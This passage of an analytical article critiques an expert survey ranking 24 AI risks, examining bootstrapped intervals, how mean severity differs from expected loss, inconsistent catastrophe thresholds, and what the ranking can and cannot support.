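The probabilities differ more. The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew random panels from the real one, with some experts repeated and others missing, and recalculated the average each time. The intervals show how much the result might change with a different sample of similar experts. All five contain every value from 16.9% to 18.1%, but overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference between averages. If we treat the estimates as independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between dangerous capabilities and false information about 1% of the time, and a gap as large as the one between dangerous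 capabilities and competitive dynamics about 15% of the time.

Bootstrapping can't detect a bias that the whole panel shares. The researchers invited 826 people through a database and referrals, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The experts also saw one another's answers, so their final ratings weren't independent, and intervals that assume they were may be too narrow.

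Different people also rated different risks, and some groups may have been more pessimistic than others. Competitive dynamics was rated by 68 experts and false information by 71. If the first group generally gave catastrophes 30% higher probabilities than the second, that alone would explain the difference between 16.6% and 12.8%. The study's data are public, so an analyst could check this by comparing two risks using only the experts who rated both.

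An average can also hide disagreement among experts. If 80 experts give a catastrophe a 7% chance and 20 give it 80%, the average is 21.6%, although no expert gave an estimate close to that. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how many points to give the catastrophic level. They disagreed most about risks with no historical record, including dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals or values).

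### From severity levels to expected losses

Saeri and colleagues cite the ISO 31000 standard as advising organisations to prioritise risks by likelihood-weighted impact, although the standard doesn't prescribe a method. The severity levels are roughly logarithmic, so mean severity doesn't measure expected loss. Across the first four financial levels, the limits rise about a hundredfold from one level to the next. The lower limit of the catastrophic level is a thousand times that of the severe level.

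Suppose a typical substantial loss is $10 million, a severe one is $1 billion and a catastrophic one is $1 trillion, which are the midpoints of the financial bands on a logarithmic scale. Moving a single percentage point to the catastrophic level then adds about $10 billion to the expected loss. A 100% chance of a severe loss adds only $1 billion. Two invented risks show how much the mean severity can hide:

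| Invented risk | Points | Mean severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 substantial, 50 severe | 3.5 | $0.5 billion |
| Q | 20 minor, 30 substantial, 30 severe, 20 catastrophic | 3.5 | $200 billion |

They have the same score, but Q's expected loss is about 400 times as large. Averaging the level numbers is similar to averaging logarithms, so the result reflects the size of a typical outcome and gives little weight to rare disasters.

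With these dollar values, the expected loss depends almost entirely on the chance of catastrophe. The study's table of leading risks gives exact probabilities for only five, but the researchers report enough to estimate two more. They say pragmatic mitigations would lower the chance of catastrophe from misalignment by 8 percentage points to 9%, so it must be about 17% without them. The chance of catastrophe from governance failure, meaning regulation that fails to keep up with AI, is about 14%.

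| Risk | In the top five by mean severity? | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | 21.5% | $215 billion |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | 21.0% | $210 billion |
| Power centralisation | Yes | 18.0% | $180 billion |
| Misalignment | No | About 17% | About $170 billion |
| Competitive dynamics | Yes | 16.6% | $166 billion |
| Governance failure | No | About 14% | About $140 billion |
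| False information | Yes | 12.8% | $128 billion |

Less serious outcomes would add under $1 billion to any row. Misalignment and governance failure both move above false information in the ranking, and other risks may do so too. Environmental harm, for example, still has a 12% chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations, so its chance under business as usual could well exceed 12.8%.

Misalignment's lead over false information doesn't depend on the exact dollar values. The calculation above assumes that a catastrophe costs a thousand times as much as a severe loss. Misalignment would have the larger expected loss at any ratio above about 20, even if every non-catastrophic outcome of false information were severe and every non-catastrophic outcome of misalignment were harmless.

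The ranking depends on the assumption that catastrophes from every risk are equally large on average. The experts weren't asked how large a catastrophe would be if it happened, and the top bands are wide. The top financial band covers at least a hundredfold range, and the top band for deaths runs from one million to everyone alive. If catastrophes caused by false information were on average 1.7 times as large as those caused by dangerous capabilities, the two risks would have the same expected loss.

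The same problem affects the whole list. According to the researchers, all 24 risks have at least about a 5% chance of catastrophe, so the highest chance is at most a little over four times the lowest. Suppose these probabilities are exactly right, but the average size of a catastrophe typically differs from $1 trillion by a factor of 3, independently for each risk. A risk with a 5% chance would then have a larger expected loss than dangerous capabilities about one time in six, and false information would more than one time in three.

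MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* chart, on the project's website, plots each risk's mean severity against its chance of causing at least substantial harm. Both values come from the same 100 points, although the chart looks like a risk matrix. Mean severity already includes likelihood, so multiplying the two values would count likelihood twice.

### What counts as a catastrophe?

The levels don't match across kinds of harm. Substantial harm starts at one death or $1 million, while catastrophic harm starts at about a million deaths or $100 billion, which is only $100,000 per death. US regulators value a life at over $10 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules, which would make a million deaths equivalent to over $10 trillion. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, so a financial loss of that size would put a risk on the same level as human extinction.

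Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, also at the catastrophic level, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They first tested the scale on six people, which led them to raise the lower limit for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one expert asked which level to use for them.

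The expected loss depends heavily on whether an expert calls a loss severe or catastrophic. If an expert gives a $50 billion loss a 20% chance, that loss should add $10 billion to the expected loss. With the dollar values used above, it adds $0.2 billion if the expert calls it severe and $200 billion if the expert calls it catastrophic.

The experts' written comments also show that they interpreted the question in different ways. One wrote that scams using AI already exceeded the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, which makes sense only if the expert was adding up losses over five years. An expert who imagined a single $100 billion event would have given a much lower probability. The scale also counts losses without subtracting benefits, so, as another expert pointed out, if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic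 even if AI made society much richer overall.

Experts also differed on how to rate risks that do harm mainly by causing other risks. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to unsafe AI systems. Another rated lack of transparency low because the harms it leads to were already listed under other names. Both approaches are reasonable, but a ranking that mixes them can put one cause far above another that does as much damage.

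The ranks also depend on how the list divides up the risks. If it had split weapons and cyberattacks into two entries, each with an independent 11% chance of catastrophe, both would rank below false information, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe would still be 21%. The list has separate entries for false information, deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality. A single entry covering all three might have ranked higher than any of them.

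The rating for the welfare of AI systems, one of the 24 risks, can't be compared with the others because none of the ten kinds of harm covered harm to an AI system. The researchers left this risk out of the main charts and warn readers not to take its low rating as a sign that experts consider it unimportant.

### A different question and a different scenario

The study also asked experts to pick the three risks they were most concerned about. Everyone could choose from the full list, so these answers avoid the problem of different people rating different risks.

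| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. Sampling error is five or six percentage points either way, so the order within these five is unreliable. But competitive dynamics and false information are not among them. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities are in the top five on both measures. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the top concerns but only twentieth by mean severity.

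Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen well-publicised risks outside their own field, or may care about something that the severity scale doesn't measure. The written comments support the second explanation. One expert left out likely harms that they expected people to control, and another chose the loss of human autonomy partly because they expected people to neglect it. Both considered where action was most needed as well as how much harm each risk would do.

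The ranking also changes under pragmatic mitigations. Competitive dynamics falls from a 16.6% chance of catastrophe to 7%. Weapons and cyberattacks falls to 12%, as does dangerous capabilities, which puts both level with environmental harm. Inequality and unemployment is next at 11%, tied with power centralisation. The five risks that stay above 10% would look more urgent to someone who expects governments and companies to make a reasonable effort.

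The size of each drop is not a reliable guide to where to spend money. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities each fall by about 10 points, compared with 7 for power centralisation, but the researchers kept the mitigation scenario deliberately vague, so the experts may have imagined different policies with different costs. Saeri and colleagues also point out that higher probabilities have more room to fall, and that some of the mitigations the experts had in mind may already be under way.

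The drops in mean severity are suspiciously similar across the 24 risks, ranging only from 0.36 to 0.53. One expert noticed that their ratings had shifted by about 5 points between the scenarios, and wondered how much of the shift came from a bias towards round numbers. If many experts moved their ratings by a similar number of points for every risk, the drops are weak evidence of which risks are easiest to reduce.

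The researchers did not ask how well particular measures would work, what they would cost or how tractable each risk is. They list this as a limitation and say their priorities are based on perceived danger rather than a comparison of costs and benefits.

### How much of the risk comes from AI?

Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, announced the results on an online forum in June (Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*). A reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. Grilo suggested that if they would barely change, AI might be associated with the risks only because people are building it into almost everything, not because it has increased them.

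This is a serious objection, because the experts rated how likely each risk was to cause harm, not how much more likely AI made it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by 2030 would be 15% without AI and is 21% with it. Some experts might answer 21% because AI will be involved in most attacks, while others might answer 6% because that is what AI adds. The gap between these two answers probably varies across the list. Cybercrime and environmental damage were large problems before modern AI, whereas misalignment can't happen without AI. Counting only the harm that AI adds could therefore move misalignment up the ranking.

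The objection matters even more for the study's conclusion about acceptable risk. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT project's public summary, says that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, describes the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reach that 10% level.

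That conclusion depends on comparing each risk with a fixed limit of 10%, so an error shared by all the ratings could change it. Saeri and colleagues say the panel's judgements agree with those on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. If the experts' probabilities were all ten times too high, the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would be about 2%. The researchers describe the 10% limit as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it.

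The meaning of "catastrophic" may matter more than the probability. The paper cites US agencies' guidelines for dam safety, which are largely about preventing deaths. A 2% chance of a million deaths within five years would be far too high by any such standard, but a 2% chance that the world loses $100 billion might be acceptable, because that loss is less than 0.02% of five years of world economic output. We can't tell from the ratings which of these the experts had in mind.

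The probabilities also add up to a surprisingly high total, about 2.6 if we use the reported figures for the seven risks in the table of expected losses and the lowest values consistent with the study for the rest. The panel's averages therefore imply that, on average, at least 2.6 of the 24 risks will cause a catastrophe by 2030, however strongly the risks are correlated. One disaster could count under several headings, so this need not mean several separate disasters. The researchers didn't ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against using their figures to estimate it.

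### Which parts of the ranking survive?

Three risks rank high on every measure in the study. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation are in the top five by mean severity and among the top five concerns. Their reported chances of catastrophe are also among the highest, and stay above 10% under pragmatic mitigations. They form a reasonable top tier, though the evidence doesn't settle their order. The same panel produced all the measures, so a bias towards these subjects could have affected every measure.

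Misalignment and competitive dynamics come closest to joining the top tier. Misalignment has about the same chance of catastrophe as power centralisation, but a lower mean severity. Competitive dynamics has a high mean severity, but falls a long way with pragmatic mitigations. False information is in the top tier only by mean severity, which is a poor guide to expected harm.

The ranking has no reliable bottom tier. Overreliance ranks twentieth by one measure and eighth by another, and a low-ranked risk could have a larger expected loss than a high-ranked one if its catastrophes were several times worse. A government that dropped the bottom ten risks from its plans would be relying on differences the study can't establish.

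The ranking can still help a research funder choose which risks to investigate first, as long as the funder returns to the others later. It is a poor basis for dividing a safety budget because it does not reliably estimate how much harm each risk would cause or show how spending would change that harm.

The study may be more useful for deciding who should act. Slattery told MIT Sloan that a main purpose was to work out "who needs to do what differently". For nearly all the risks, the typical expert gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as regulators, one of the two highest ratings for responsibility. These ratings don't depend on the dollar value of a catastrophe. But they are partly value judgements, so agreement among experts doesn't settle who should be responsible.

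Saeri and colleagues recommend further studies to agree on a better severity scale and to assess how effective and practical particular mitigations are. A new survey could also ask experts how large a catastrophe from each risk would probably be, and how much of that catastrophe's probability is due to AI. Asking every expert to rate the same few risks would show whether some groups are more pessimistic than others.
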